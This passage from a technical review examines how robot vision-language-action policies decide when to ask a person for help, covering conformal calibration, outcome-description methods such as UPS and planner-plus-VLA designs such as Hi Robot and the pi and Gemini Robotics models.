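The overall benefit is small for the amount of help. Handing a random half of all decisions to the expert raised success by less than three points, and on LIBERO-Object it lowered success from 72.0% to 70.8%. The expert may not be very good, or switching between the two policies may itself cause failures. Liu and colleagues do not report the expert's success rate on its own, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

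The expert was a trained policy, and the demonstrations it learned from included the calibration and test sets. A person could hardly supply single action chunks at every other decision point.

On LIBERO's long tasks, where the target was only 40%, $\pi_0$-FAST reached 42.7% with help at 66% of decision points. In the *SAFE* experiments, it completed 60.2% of the tasks in the same suite without help. The set-ups differ because Liu and colleagues had further trained the model to use retrieved demonstrations. Still, a developer choosing between these two set-ups would get a higher success rate from the model without that training or an expert's help.

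### Test results below what calibration required

With ten candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, a threshold meets the 20% limit on failures only if the policy fails in at most 25 of 200 calibration episodes, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the tests, the thresholds certified for $\pi_0$-FAST gave success rates of 83.2%, 78.9% and 83.1%. On the long tasks, a threshold needed a success rate of about 49.5% in calibration, and the success rate in the test was 42.7%.

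Some decline in success from calibration to test is normal, because the procedure favors thresholds that did well in calibration partly by chance. But in 11 of the 12 settings, test success was below the minimum a threshold needed in calibration to pass.

The pattern is clearer in an experiment with only 50 calibration instances. A threshold could pass the 20% limit only with two or fewer failures, which means at least 96% success, yet the success rate in the tests was 79% to 84%. A robot that truly succeeds 84% of the time has less than a 1% chance of so few failures at any one threshold. Either the calibration episodes were easier than the test episodes, or the experiments used a less strict test than the one Liu and colleagues describe. The procedure's mathematics is standard and sound, but the 11 targets met are weaker evidence for the procedure than they appear.

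In the same experiment, increasing the number of calibration instances from 50 to 400 lowered the average ask rate from 55% to 46%, while success stayed at about 72%. With more data, the program can certify thresholds closer to the limit.

### Recalibrating after each memory update

Each time the expert helps, R2-VLA can save the situation and the expert's action, and later add them to the memory it retrieves examples from. Adding them changes the VLA's behavior without changing its weights. The old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds, because the same camera image may bring up different examples.

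R2-VLA therefore works in rounds. During each round, the memory and the threshold stay fixed while the program collects the expert's corrections. After the round, it adds the corrections to the memory, draws new calibration episodes and repeats the procedure. To make the guarantee hold across all rounds, it divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds. With five rounds, ten candidates and 95% overall confidence, each candidate has to pass at the 0.001 level, which allows 22 failures in 200 episodes instead of the 25 allowed with a single round.

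With $\pi_0$-FAST, success rose and the ask rate fell as the memory grew. After the first update, success was at or above the target in every round. The calibrated threshold moved differently across suites, so a developer could not have guessed the correction without running the episodes.

A developer who fine-tunes a VLA on a helper's corrections has to recalibrate the threshold for the same reason.

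### What this costs on a real robot

Ten candidates with 200 one-minute episodes each take 33 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the scene, and a helper has to be available throughout. Five rounds of memory updates would take 167 hours. Liu and colleagues worked only in simulation, where the program can run all of this unattended.

A developer can reduce testing on the real robot by choosing one candidate threshold beforehand, in a simulator or from earlier recordings, and testing only that one. The guarantee still holds as long as the choice doesn't use the calibration episodes. The starting positions of those episodes must be independent and represent the robot's actual work, but they don't need to be identical.

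Even then, strict limits require many episodes. At 90% confidence, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes at least 45 episodes with no failures, and certifying a rate of at most 1% takes at least 230.

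## Turning sampled actions into a short list of described outcomes

A robot can call for help when a score exceeds its threshold, but the score alone doesn't provide a question for the helper to answer. KnowNo's robot could ask which bowl the person meant because it had a list of options. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) builds such a list for policies that output continuous actions. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes those outcomes in words. It then calibrates over the descriptions much as KnowNo does over written steps.

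### From ten movements to a few options

UPS makes a decision at the start of each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing:

1. The policy generates an action chunk from the current camera images. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after given actions, predicts the images that would follow. The policy generates its next chunk from the last predicted image, and so on to the end of the phase. The program does this for ten samples.
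2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in one sentence.
3. The program groups sentences with the same meaning, keeps one from each group and adds "none of the above".
4. A second vision-language model gives each option a probability.
5. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.

The first step has to cover a whole phase because a single chunk is so short that the outcomes would look alike.

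What the robot does next depends on which options remain:

| Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|
| One described outcome | Execute the matching sequence |
| Several options | Ask a question, rewrite the instruction with the answer, and score the options again |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to correct the movement by hand |

Measures of spread compare movements, so they count two good ways of grasping a pot as disagreement. UPS compares outcomes, so if both grasps lift the pot and are described only as lifting it, they become one option and the robot has no reason to ask for help.

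Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had already combined sampling, prediction and description in FOREWARN, the system presented in *From Foresight to Forethought*. It picks the option that a vision-language model judges best, but it doesn't use calibration or ask the user questions.

### One instruction, from samples to question

In one of the UPS tasks, a robot arm inserts a block into a hole in a tabletop. A person says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole." Some sampled sequences end with the block in the back left hole, some with it in the back right hole, and some fail to insert it. Adding "none of the above" gives four options. The table shows their probabilities for this instruction and two others.

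| Option | "Back left corner" | "Dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.35. For the dominant-hand instruction, the left and right holes both pass, so the robot asks, "Do you want it on the left or right?" When the person says left, the model rewrites the instruction to name the left hole and scores the options again. The probabilities should now resemble those in the first column, where only one option passes, and the robot executes a sequence that ends in the left hole. For the front left hole, which none of the samples reached, only "none of the above" passes, and the robot asks for a physical correction.

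With a threshold of 0.45, no option would remain for the dominant-hand instruction. The UPS decision rule does not cover an empty set, but KnowNo's does, because the robot asks for help whenever the number of remaining options is not exactly one.

### The 69th smallest of 80 scores

For each task, Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 sequences, each with a starting scene and an instruction. Half the instructions were ambiguous. Each sequence contains two or three decisions, and a person marked every right option at each one. The sequence's score comes from its worst decision:

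$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} P(y \mid x_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ is the set of correct options at decision $i$. When several options are correct, KnowNo's score uses the most probable one, so its prediction set needs to contain only one of them, whereas UPS uses the least probable, so its set must contain them all. UPS requires all of them so that the robot doesn't guess which one the user has in mind.

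For 85% coverage, the program multiplies 81 by 0.85 to get 68.85 and rounds up to 69, so the quantile $\hat q$ is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. A new sequence has a 69/81 (85.2%) chance of scoring no higher than $\hat q$. This chance is an average over calibration sets. To guarantee 85% coverage for 99% of calibration sets, as KnowNo does, the program would have to use the 76th smallest score.

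When an ambiguous sequence has two right options, they cannot both have more than half the probability, so the sequence scores at least 0.5. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly all ambiguous sequences scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all others scored below 0.5. The 69th smallest score therefore falls among the ambiguous sequences, which puts the threshold $1-\hat q$ between 0.30 and 0.50.

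Most of the 11 sequences that score above $\hat q$ must then be ambiguous too. Unless many scores are tied, coverage on the calibration data is close to 100% for clear instructions but only 70% to 80% for ambiguous ones. A developer who wants 85% coverage for ambiguous instructions should calibrate on those 40 sequences separately, using the 35th smallest score as the threshold.

Requiring the set to contain every right option can also cause needless questions. One ambiguous instruction for a task with two bins is "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable". Either bin would do, but the calibration requires both to be in the set, so the robot should ask which one.

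### Averaging over what the user might mean

A vision-language model asked directly for probabilities tends to put too much on one option, even when the instruction leaves the choice open. Calibration would compensate by making the robot ask more often, so Yuan and colleagues spread the probability before calibrating. The model lists the intentions $\theta$ that the user might have, gives each a probability, and scores the options separately for each intention. The program then averages:

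$$P(y \mid \text{instruction}) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{instruction}).$$

Suppose all ten samples put the block in the right hole, and the instruction again mentions the dominant hand. The only options are "right hole" and "none of the above". When asked directly, the model assigns a high probability to the right hole, without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Now suppose it assigns each hand a probability of 0.5 and, for each hand, assigns 0.95 to the option that fits. The right hole gets $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, and so does "none of the above". Both pass the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the user says they are left-handed, "none of the above" rises to 0.95 and the robot asks for a correction.

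The prompts help the model find these intentions. In a simulated task where the robot puts a nut on a peg, one prompt lists the handle's direction as a likely source of ambiguity, and another instructs the model to treat left- and right-handed users as equally likely. The method may work less well for ambiguities the developer did not foresee.

Yuan and colleagues compared averaging over intentions with two simpler scoring methods. Direct scoring was either overconfident or had coverage far below the target. When the model first reasoned step by step about whether the instruction was ambiguous, it often overpredicted ambiguity, and the robot asked questions nearly 100% of the time. Averaging over intentions, combined with conformal prediction, gave coverage of at least 85% and the best balance between coverage and unnecessary questions.

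In all these tests, the model wrote out its probabilities as numbers. KnowNo's method, which reads the probability of each option's letter, worked worse because the model favored certain letters. In simulation, no scoring method based on letter probabilities reached the target coverage at a reasonable question rate.

### Success with and without questions

The experiments covered three tasks. In the first two, a real arm placed a cup in one of two bins and inserted a block in one of two holes. In the third, a simulated arm put a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. For each task, each method had 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. Each cell shows success with clear instructions, then with ambiguous ones.

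| Method | Cup | Block | Nut (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% | 45% / 25% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% | 65% / 25% |
| UPS | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% | 60% / 55% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% | 70% / 65% |

(For FOREWARN with ambiguous nut instructions, the paper's chart gives 25% and its detailed breakdown 0%.)

With clear instructions, most of the improvement came from choosing among samples, which FOREWARN also does. The success counts for UPS and FOREWARN differed by only one trial in 20 on each task. With ambiguous instructions, UPS succeeded in 35 of 60 trials across the three tasks, compared with 23 of 60 for FOREWARN. FOREWARN could not ask the user questions, so this comparison mainly measures the value of asking. A robot that always asked might have done as well on ambiguous instructions, but it would also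 have asked needless questions about clear ones.

A justified request for physical help is a failure in the table but a correct decision under the guarantee. With these requests counted as correct, UPS decided correctly in 36 of 40 cup trials (90%) and 32 of 40 nut trials (80%). The nut result is below the 85% target, but chance could explain the shortfall. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the nut and block tasks to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact.

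In the ambiguous cup trials, FOREWARN executed a wrong action 8 times in 20 and UPS did so twice. UPS's two errors may have come from the step after it asks the person a question. At that point a model rewrites the instruction and scores the options again, whereas in KnowNo the person picks an option directly. The calibration sequences did not include this second round of scoring.

### Requests for correction and what the robot learned

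When only "none of the above" remains, the robot picks one of its sampled sequences and asks a person to correct it with a hand controller. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with two older ones by intervention rate, the share of time steps in an episode at which a person intervened. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and intervenes at will. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree about the next action.

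| Method | Cup | Block | Nut (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

UPS needed far less help than EnsembleDAgger, as one would expect if uncertainty about actions often does not matter. UPS and HG-DAgger differed by only 0.01 on the block task. The measure also favors UPS by counting each question as one time step, however long the person takes to answer. But it leaves out the effort of constantly watching the robot, which HG-DAgger requires.

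The robot then learned from the corrections. Yuan and colleagues kept the original policy fixed and trained a small network to predict the difference between the person's action and the policy's:

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{policy}}.$$

A second network determines when to add this difference. Afterwards, five of the ten samples can use the correction and the other five come from the original policy, so the robot keeps its existing abilities. The developer then has to recalibrate the threshold.

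Learning raised UPS's success by 5 to 10 percentage points with clear instructions and by 10 to 15 points with ambiguous ones. In the cup task, justified requests for physical help dropped from 6 of 40 trials to none, while wrong actions rose from 3 to 6. The robot may have become less likely to stop when it should, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the same kind of correction on the same number of episodes from each older method. With HG-DAgger's corrections, the robot reached 50% and 55% on the cup task and 30% and 40% on the block task, far below UPS. But these robots executed a single action without choosing among samples or asking questions. HG-DAgger's corrections added up to 20 percentage points over the policy alone. On two of the three tasks, they added at least as much as UPS gained from its own corrections. The final success rates therefore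 don't show that UPS collects better training data.

### When a description is wrong

The coverage theorem applies to the descriptions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it extends to the robot's actual behavior only if the world model predicts each outcome correctly and the description is accurate and complete. For example, if the predicted images show the block in the hole but the real block jams, the robot fails even though the prediction set can contain the right description.

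In FOREWARN, Wu, Tian and colleagues measured how often descriptions of outcomes were correct. Their vision-language model, fine-tuned to read the world model's internal predictions, was correct 87% of the time for grasping a cup and 75% for picking up a bag of chips. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, was correct 36% of the time for the cup and 33% for the chips when given predicted images. With real images of the outcomes, it reached only 61% and 43%, so inaccurate predictions did not cause all of its errors.

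UPS uses a general model without fine-tuning but asks it for much simpler descriptions. The prompt for the cup task defines success as the cup standing upright in either bin and includes labeled example images. This probably makes the descriptions more accurate, but the developer has then already specified the main outcomes for each phase.

If a description were correct 87% of the time at each of two decisions, independently, both would be correct in 76% of episodes. Combined with 85% coverage, this would guarantee correct descriptions and a complete set in only 61% of episodes. A developer could avoid relying on the descriptions by executing the sampled sequences from the same starting state during calibration and marking the ones that succeed as correct. The coverage would then apply to actual outcomes, but this would be slow outside a simulator.

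### When "none of the above" is the right answer

"None of the above" means that none of the ten samples would do what the user wants. The policy might still be capable of it, since ten samples can miss an outcome the policy produces only occasionally. In that case, the robot asks for a physical correction when another ten samples might have been enough.

Such gaps were common in the UPS experiments. In the hardware calibration data, 10 of 40 clear instructions had no suitable sample in the placing phase. The demonstrations covered both destinations, and a policy that chose at random between two successful placements would miss a given one in only about 1 in 1,000 sets of ten samples. The policy must therefore strongly favor one destination in a given scene or often fail to place the object.

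Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how often choosing among samples can help. They used a model that generates actions together with predicted images, and tested 16 samples at each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks. They executed the start of each sample from the same state, then let the policy continue. Their figures imply that all 16 samples led to success at 32 moments, all 16 failed at 10, and the choice mattered only at the other six. "None of the above" would have been the right answer at the 10 moments where every sample failed.

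At these six moments, a vision-language model that compared the predicted and current images never picked a successful sample, while random choice would have picked about one. Selecting samples that were further apart did not reveal successes at any other moments. This test is harder than the task in UPS, because the samples differed only in a short burst of actions instead of a whole phase. Even so, the result is a reason to check that a policy's samples lead to different outcomes before building a list from them.

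### Prediction takes seconds

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose among six movements: 0.1 seconds for the world model, 1.3 for the descriptions and 2.3 for the choice. UPS has ten samples to describe and queries the scoring model several times, so it probably also takes seconds. A delay of this length is acceptable when the robot pauses two or three times per task and nothing else is moving, but it is too long when the robot has to catch a slipping mug.

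Between decisions, the robot executes the chosen sequence, which the policy generated from predicted images. If the block slips halfway through, the robot can't use UPS to ask for help until the next decision, at the end of the phase. A fast failure score with its own threshold could run during that time.

Some methods choose among sampled actions faster by not describing their outcomes. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a small network on the outcomes of past episodes to score sampled action chunks. The robot executes the highest-scoring chunk, but it has no described outcomes to offer a person as options.

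### Small tests, and no VLA

With 20 trials per cell, a measured success rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The evidence is weakest on whether UPS recognizes when the policy is incapable, because each test set had only five or six such cases. Even if UPS had handled five out of five correctly, its true rate could be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The simulated test used separate instructions from calibration, but the real-robot tests drew theirs from the same list, so they provide little evidence about new wordings.

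All the policies in the UPS experiments were diffusion policies, which also turn noise into continuous actions. Each was trained on 100 or 120 demonstrations of a single task. The developer also had to train a world model for each task, on 350 recorded episodes for each real task and 700 for the simulated one. Yuan and colleagues say that the method works with any policy that can produce varied samples, including a VLA, but they did not test it with a VLA.

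*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, the closest test with a VLA. SEAL samples ten action sequences from a version of $\pi_0$, predicts their outcomes and has GPT-4o check those outcomes against the intended step. On new combinations of familiar LIBERO tasks, ten samples increased success by 15% over one. A flow-based VLA can therefore produce samples different enough for selection to help. The reported time was 347 milliseconds, but SEAL predicted outcomes by running copies of the simulator, which a real robot cannot do. It also has no calibrated threshold and does not ask a person for help when every sample is bad.

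The diffusion policies in UPS respond only to what the robot observes, so their samples can include both holes whatever the user said. If a VLA replaced them, its samples would also depend on the instruction. If the VLA interprets "my dominant-hand side hole" as the right hole, all ten samples may go there, leaving the left hole off the list. Averaging over intentions could still make the robot ask for help through the "none of the above" option. After the user answers, the program should draw new samples with the rewritten instruction before it asks for a physical correction.

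## Robots that choose the next step in words before they move

UPS writes its descriptions after the policy has sampled possible movements. In many current robots, by contrast, a model first writes the next step as a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and a VLA then turns the command into motion. These robots have a language-level decision point, where they have chosen a step in words but have not yet produced any motor command. At that point, a program can read the command and hold it back while the robot asks a person about it.

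### Hi Robot: one model plans and another moves

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, split the policy into two levels. The high-level policy, or planner, is a vision-language model that reads the camera images $I_t$ and the person's request $\ell_t$ and writes a short command $\hat\ell_t$. The low-level policy is $\pi_0$, which turns the command into an action chunk $A_t$:

$$\hat\ell_t \sim p^{\text{hi}}(\,\cdot \mid I_t, \ell_t), \qquad A_t \sim p^{\text{lo}}(\,\cdot \mid I_t, \hat\ell_t, q_t).$$

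Here $q_t$ is the position of the robot's joints and gripper. $\pi_0$ never receives the original request, so asking for a vegetarian sandwich can affect the motion only through the planner's commands.

The planner writes a new command every second, or immediately if the person speaks. At $\pi_0$'s usual pace of one chunk every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, each command covers one or two chunks. With a fixed timer, the planner doesn't have to detect when a step is finished, and Shi and colleagues found that it worked well.

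A person can interrupt at any time by typing or speaking, and speech recognition software turns speech into text for the planner. Because the planner also receives the camera images, it can link "that's not trash" to the bowl in the gripper. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the person can tell the robot to go back to the earlier request.

The planner can also add a sentence for the robot to say aloud, for example to confirm or clarify a request. The program removes this sentence from the command, plays it through a speech synthesizer and passes the rest to $\pi_0$. Speaking therefore doesn't stop the arm. To turn a clarifying question into a request for help, a developer would have to withhold the command until the person answers.

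The planner's training also gives little reason to expect it to ask questions at the right moments. Shi and colleagues divided recorded demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and labeled each one. They then gave the images and label to a larger vision-language model, which generated a request that could have led to that skill and a reply from the robot. For "pick up the lettuce", the request might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" These examples train the planner to give sensible replies, but not to ask when it is uncertain about the next step, because the model that generated the replies was given that step.

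### Better commands than GPT-4o, and an expert who did better still

The experiments used three kinds of robot for three tasks: clearing a table, making a sandwich and collecting groceries. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the scorer did not know which method was running. Instruction accuracy was the share of the planner's commands that fit both the request and the scene, and task progress was the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

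Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was on average over 40% higher than the same system's with GPT-4o as the planner. GPT-4o's prompt included an instruction to choose from a list of the most common skill labels, but it still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". It also produced commands to pick up new objects when the gripper was already full.

$\pi_0$ without a planner did not react to interruptions. Training it on the same invented requests did not make up for the missing planner, and it often cleared everything when told to clear away only the yellowish things.

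In another comparison, a human expert typed the commands in place of the planner, and $\pi_0$ carried them out almost flawlessly. Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from reasoning, not movement. This means a person could have prevented most of them with words alone, which is encouraging for requests for help. However, the expert chose the commands they thought most likely to work, and an ordinary user would not know which wordings $\pi_0$ follows best. Shi and colleagues also did not measure whether the robot's own questions were necessary or useful.

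Hi Robot's steps last one to three seconds, so a developer would also have to limit how often it asks for help. A one-minute task contains 20 to 60 steps, and a robot that asked for help on 5% of them would interrupt the person one to three times a minute.

### Where the words appear in newer systems

Shi and colleagues suggested combining the planner and the VLA in one model. $\pi_{0.5}$, which Physical Intelligence, the company behind the $\pi$ models, released in April 2025, works this way. The model first writes a subtask and then generates actions for it:

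$$\pi(A_t, \hat\ell_t \mid o_t, \ell_t) = \pi(\hat\ell_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)\;\pi(A_t \mid o_t, \hat\ell_t),$$

where $o_t$ here includes only the images and the robot's state. The actions come from a flow and have no ready probability, but the subtask consists of ordinary text tokens that do.

Its successor $\pi_{0.7}$ can take its subtasks from a separate planner with the same architecture or from a person, and it can also run without a subtask (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A person can therefore coach the robot step by step through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then train the planner on the coaching so that the robot does the task alone.

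$\pi_{0.7}$ can also use a generated picture of what the cameras should show once the subtask is done. Ai and colleagues added these pictures because a command such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. A developer could show the picture to a helper along with the command, which might reveal a bad grasp that the command doesn't describe.

Google DeepMind keeps the two levels separate. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the 2025 version of its system, a reasoning model directed the robot "like a high-level brain" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The VLA also wrote out its own reasoning steps before acting, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

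The current reasoning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the model talks with people, plans the task and calls a VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a search engine. It works with any VLA, and in some tests a person operating the robot remotely took the VLA's place. The newest VLA in the family is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced on November 10 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

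ER 2 uses live video to judge when a step is finished. It sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. It found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot that asked for help whenever progress seemed to stall would need a more reliable measure than the five-level sorting.

Google DeepMind has also begun to test whether its models ask for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain. A good score would not guarantee an error rate in a particular home or factory.

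The table compares what each design gives a developer who wants to add a calibrated request for help.

| Design | Words to inspect | Alternatives and probabilities | Where the robot can pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A command every second | Token probabilities for the command, but no list of alternatives | Before the command reaches $\pi_0$ |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | The subtask | Token probabilities for the subtask, but no list | Between writing the subtask and generating actions |
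| $\pi_{0.7}$ | The subtask, and a picture of the intended result | The same, if a model wrote the subtask | Before the subtask reaches the VLA |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Conversation and calls to the VLA | None mentioned in the announcements | Before each call to the VLA |

All four designs normally produce a single next step. To get alternatives, a developer has to sample several commands or have the model list several, and then calibrate the choice among them. Reading the probabilities also requires access to the model's outputs. This is simple when developers run the model on their own computer, but may not be possible with a hosted service such as the one announced in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which lets developers fine-tune the company's latest models and run them over the internet.

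To pause, the program also has to stop the arm, preferably in a position where it can safely wait for an answer. Withholding the next command isn't enough, because the VLA may continue with the previous one.

### "Grasp the screw"

A correct command is useful only if the VLA follows it. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes a case in which the VLA didn't. A robot arm had to put a screw on a plate, with a toy corn cob and a mushroom nearby. The planner, Gemini 3.0, gave the command "Grasp the screw", but the VLA picked up the corn. The planner detected the mistake, instructed the VLA to release the corn and repeated "Grasp the screw". The VLA picked up the corn again, and on the third and fourth attempts it picked up the mushroom.

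The VLA was trained on Bridge, a dataset of real WidowX arm recordings, and none of the dataset's labels contain the word "screw". The model could probably have picked up the screw, but it could not match the word to the object.

The planner's commands in this episode were all sensible, so the episode would count as a success if a developer calibrated only the choice of command, as KnowNo does. Asking the person whether to grasp the screw would not have helped, because they would have said yes.

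### Six kinds of command

Chen and colleagues trained a VLA to follow more kinds of command, so that a planner can try another when one fails:

| Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "move left" |
| Gripper path | "move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂]" |
| Point | "grasp the object at [x, y]" |
| Combination | "move left from [x, y] to the carrot" |

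The coordinates are pixels in the camera image. With a point, the planner can direct the robot to the screw without using its name.

Image models located the objects and the gripper in existing recordings, and a Gemini model divided each recording into subtasks and described each one in all six ways, so no one had to record new demonstrations. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, the program randomly picked one of the commands that applied to each image.

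In the first experiment, a person took the planner's place. They chose when to change the command, but could do so at most once every two seconds, to keep them from steering the arm by remote control. With all six kinds of command available, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. With only one kind available, it still did better than when it received just the original task instruction.

The best kind of command depended on the task. Points and gripper paths worked best for objects the VLA couldn't identify by name, and motions worked best for tasks involving spatial relations. If a person could use only one kind, motions were the best choice. Task and subtask commands were reliable for familiar steps but weren't the best in any group of tests.

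The other experiments used models as planners. A 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to explain its reasoning and then write a command, did better than ordinary versions of OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on the same robot data. It also outperformed three earlier methods that trained VLAs on written reasoning. Results were similar whether the VLA following the commands was based on OpenVLA or $\pi_{0.5}$.

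Gemini 3.0, without fine-tuning, made more progress on multi-step tasks when it could use all six kinds of command than when it could use only subtasks. Both versions had the same history and, apart from this restriction, the same instructions, so the improvement came mainly from the richer commands. In one trial, the robot went for the wrong banana after a command that used a point, and the planner switched to a motion command to bring the gripper to the right one.

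Some failures remained because the planners could not predict which commands the VLA would follow. Sometimes a planner gave the correct next step, but the VLA instead picked up the object it had just put down. A motion command to move away without grasping might have worked, but the planners rarely found this solution.

Even the VLA's response to a motion command depends on the objects nearby. When told to move left with an empty gripper, it usually moves left and down towards something it can grasp. If a carrot and a cube are both on the right, "move right" may send it to either. A helper who says "move right" just to get the gripper out of the way could therefore start an unwanted grasp.

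These experiments did not include requests for help, but they suggest a better question for the robot to ask in the screw example. After two failed attempts with the same command, the robot could show the person the camera image and ask them to click on the screw. The click would become a point command that the VLA can follow. Chen and colleagues' interface for the human planner already worked this way. The person interrupted the robot, typed a command, clicked on the image to fill in coordinates and let the robot continue.

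Chen and colleagues also say that their approach can't easily be applied to LIBERO, because its demonstrations are too similar. A developer who wants to test requests for help with richer commands will therefore need another test bed.

### Why keep a level in words

A person can quickly answer a question such as "Should I put the plate in the bin?", but not one about raw motor commands. The robot can take the answer as its next command, so the person doesn't need a hand controller or any skill in operating an arm.

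The experiments with human planners by Shi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both support this. People guided the arm through nearly all its tasks without touching it. However, they were experts or could use several kinds of command, and they watched the robot the whole time instead of waiting for it to ask. The results show how much verbal help can achieve under good conditions, but not how much a robot would gain by occasionally asking an ordinary user.

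Steps in words are also easier to label than action chunks, and the same labels can be used to train the planner and to calibrate when it asks for help.

### What the words leave out

Some errors are hard to put into words. If a gripper is a few millimeters too high, it may need only a small correction, and "pick up the cup" is still the right command. Ai and colleagues give the example of a cleanly folded T-shirt, whose appearance is hard to describe. A planner that works only with subtasks can repeat a correct command while the robot keeps failing in the same way.

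The planner may also have little information about what its VLA can do. Shi and colleagues trained their two models separately and name this as a limitation, because each model gets information about the other's abilities only through the training examples. Such a planner can assign high confidence to a command that the VLA nearly always gets wrong. A robot that relies on the planner's confidence still needs a separate score for the movement, because that confidence applies only to the choice of step.

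Choosing the next step in words also takes time. In *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a humanoid robot for industrial safety took 0.72 to 1.23 seconds to reason in language, compared with under 50 milliseconds for fixed rules. An arm moving at 20 cm per second would travel 14 to 25 cm during that reasoning. *SafeGuard ASF* therefore runs immediate safety actions in parallel with the reasoning. ER 2 avoids pauses by reasoning about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, but the arm may then already be doing the wrong thing when the robot asks for help.

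The most serious objection is that the words may not control the motion. In Hi Robot, the person's request reaches $\pi_0$ only through the command. In $\pi_{0.7}$, the VLA can receive both the overall task and the subtask, so if a helper changes the subtask, the arm might still follow the overall task. When a single model writes its reasoning and then acts, the actions can also depend directly on the images and the original instruction. Chen and colleagues expect a VLA that receives only the command to learn fewer accidental links between task, reasoning and action.

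A developer can check whether the arm follows the step stated in words before relying on those words. From the same starting position, the robot should receive "grasp the corn" in half the trials and "grasp the screw" in the other half. If it reaches for the corn every time, a person's answer that changes only the words will not change what the arm does, however well calibrated the robot's requests for help are.

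## Calibrating the question asked at the language level

If the arm follows the step stated in words, a developer can calibrate the choice of that step much as KnowNo does, then set a separate limit on execution failures.

### From candidate steps to a question

For a robot with a planner and a VLA, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each decision, the planner writes several candidate subtasks. The program merges those with the same meaning and adds "none of these".
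2. A model gives each option a probability.
3. For calibration, a person marks the right subtask at every decision in a set of held-out episodes. Each episode's score is the lowest probability that any of its right subtasks received.
4. For a 10% error limit and 99 episodes, the program sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.
5. While the robot runs, the program keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one subtask remains, the VLA carries it out. Otherwise the arm stops and the robot asks.
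6. The program sends the person's choice to the VLA and adds the answer to the original request.

Suppose the request is "put the mug on the shelf" and the threshold is 0.20. The planner gives 0.48 to picking up the red mug, 0.41 to the blue mug, 0.04 to opening the cupboard and 0.07 to "none of these". Both mug subtasks pass the threshold, so the robot asks which mug. If the person says red, the VLA receives "pick up the red mug" and the request becomes "put the red mug on the shelf". Without the updated request, the robot might ask again if it dropped the mug.

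UPS, by Yuan and colleagues, has the model score the options again after the answer. Calibration episodes for any model that does this have to include the second round.

The options can also come from a fixed list. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), each robot in a team chooses among its skills, such as "grab", applied to known objects. Every robot gets its own prediction set, so the user can see which one needs help. The guarantee covers the whole mission, provided the robots execute every skill without error.

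*DROM* (2026) applies conformal thresholds one stage earlier, to decide whether a request names a single skill or needs a plan. It sets the thresholds from the similarity among people's wordings for the same skill. A request for one skill goes straight to that skill, and a language model breaks other requests into steps.

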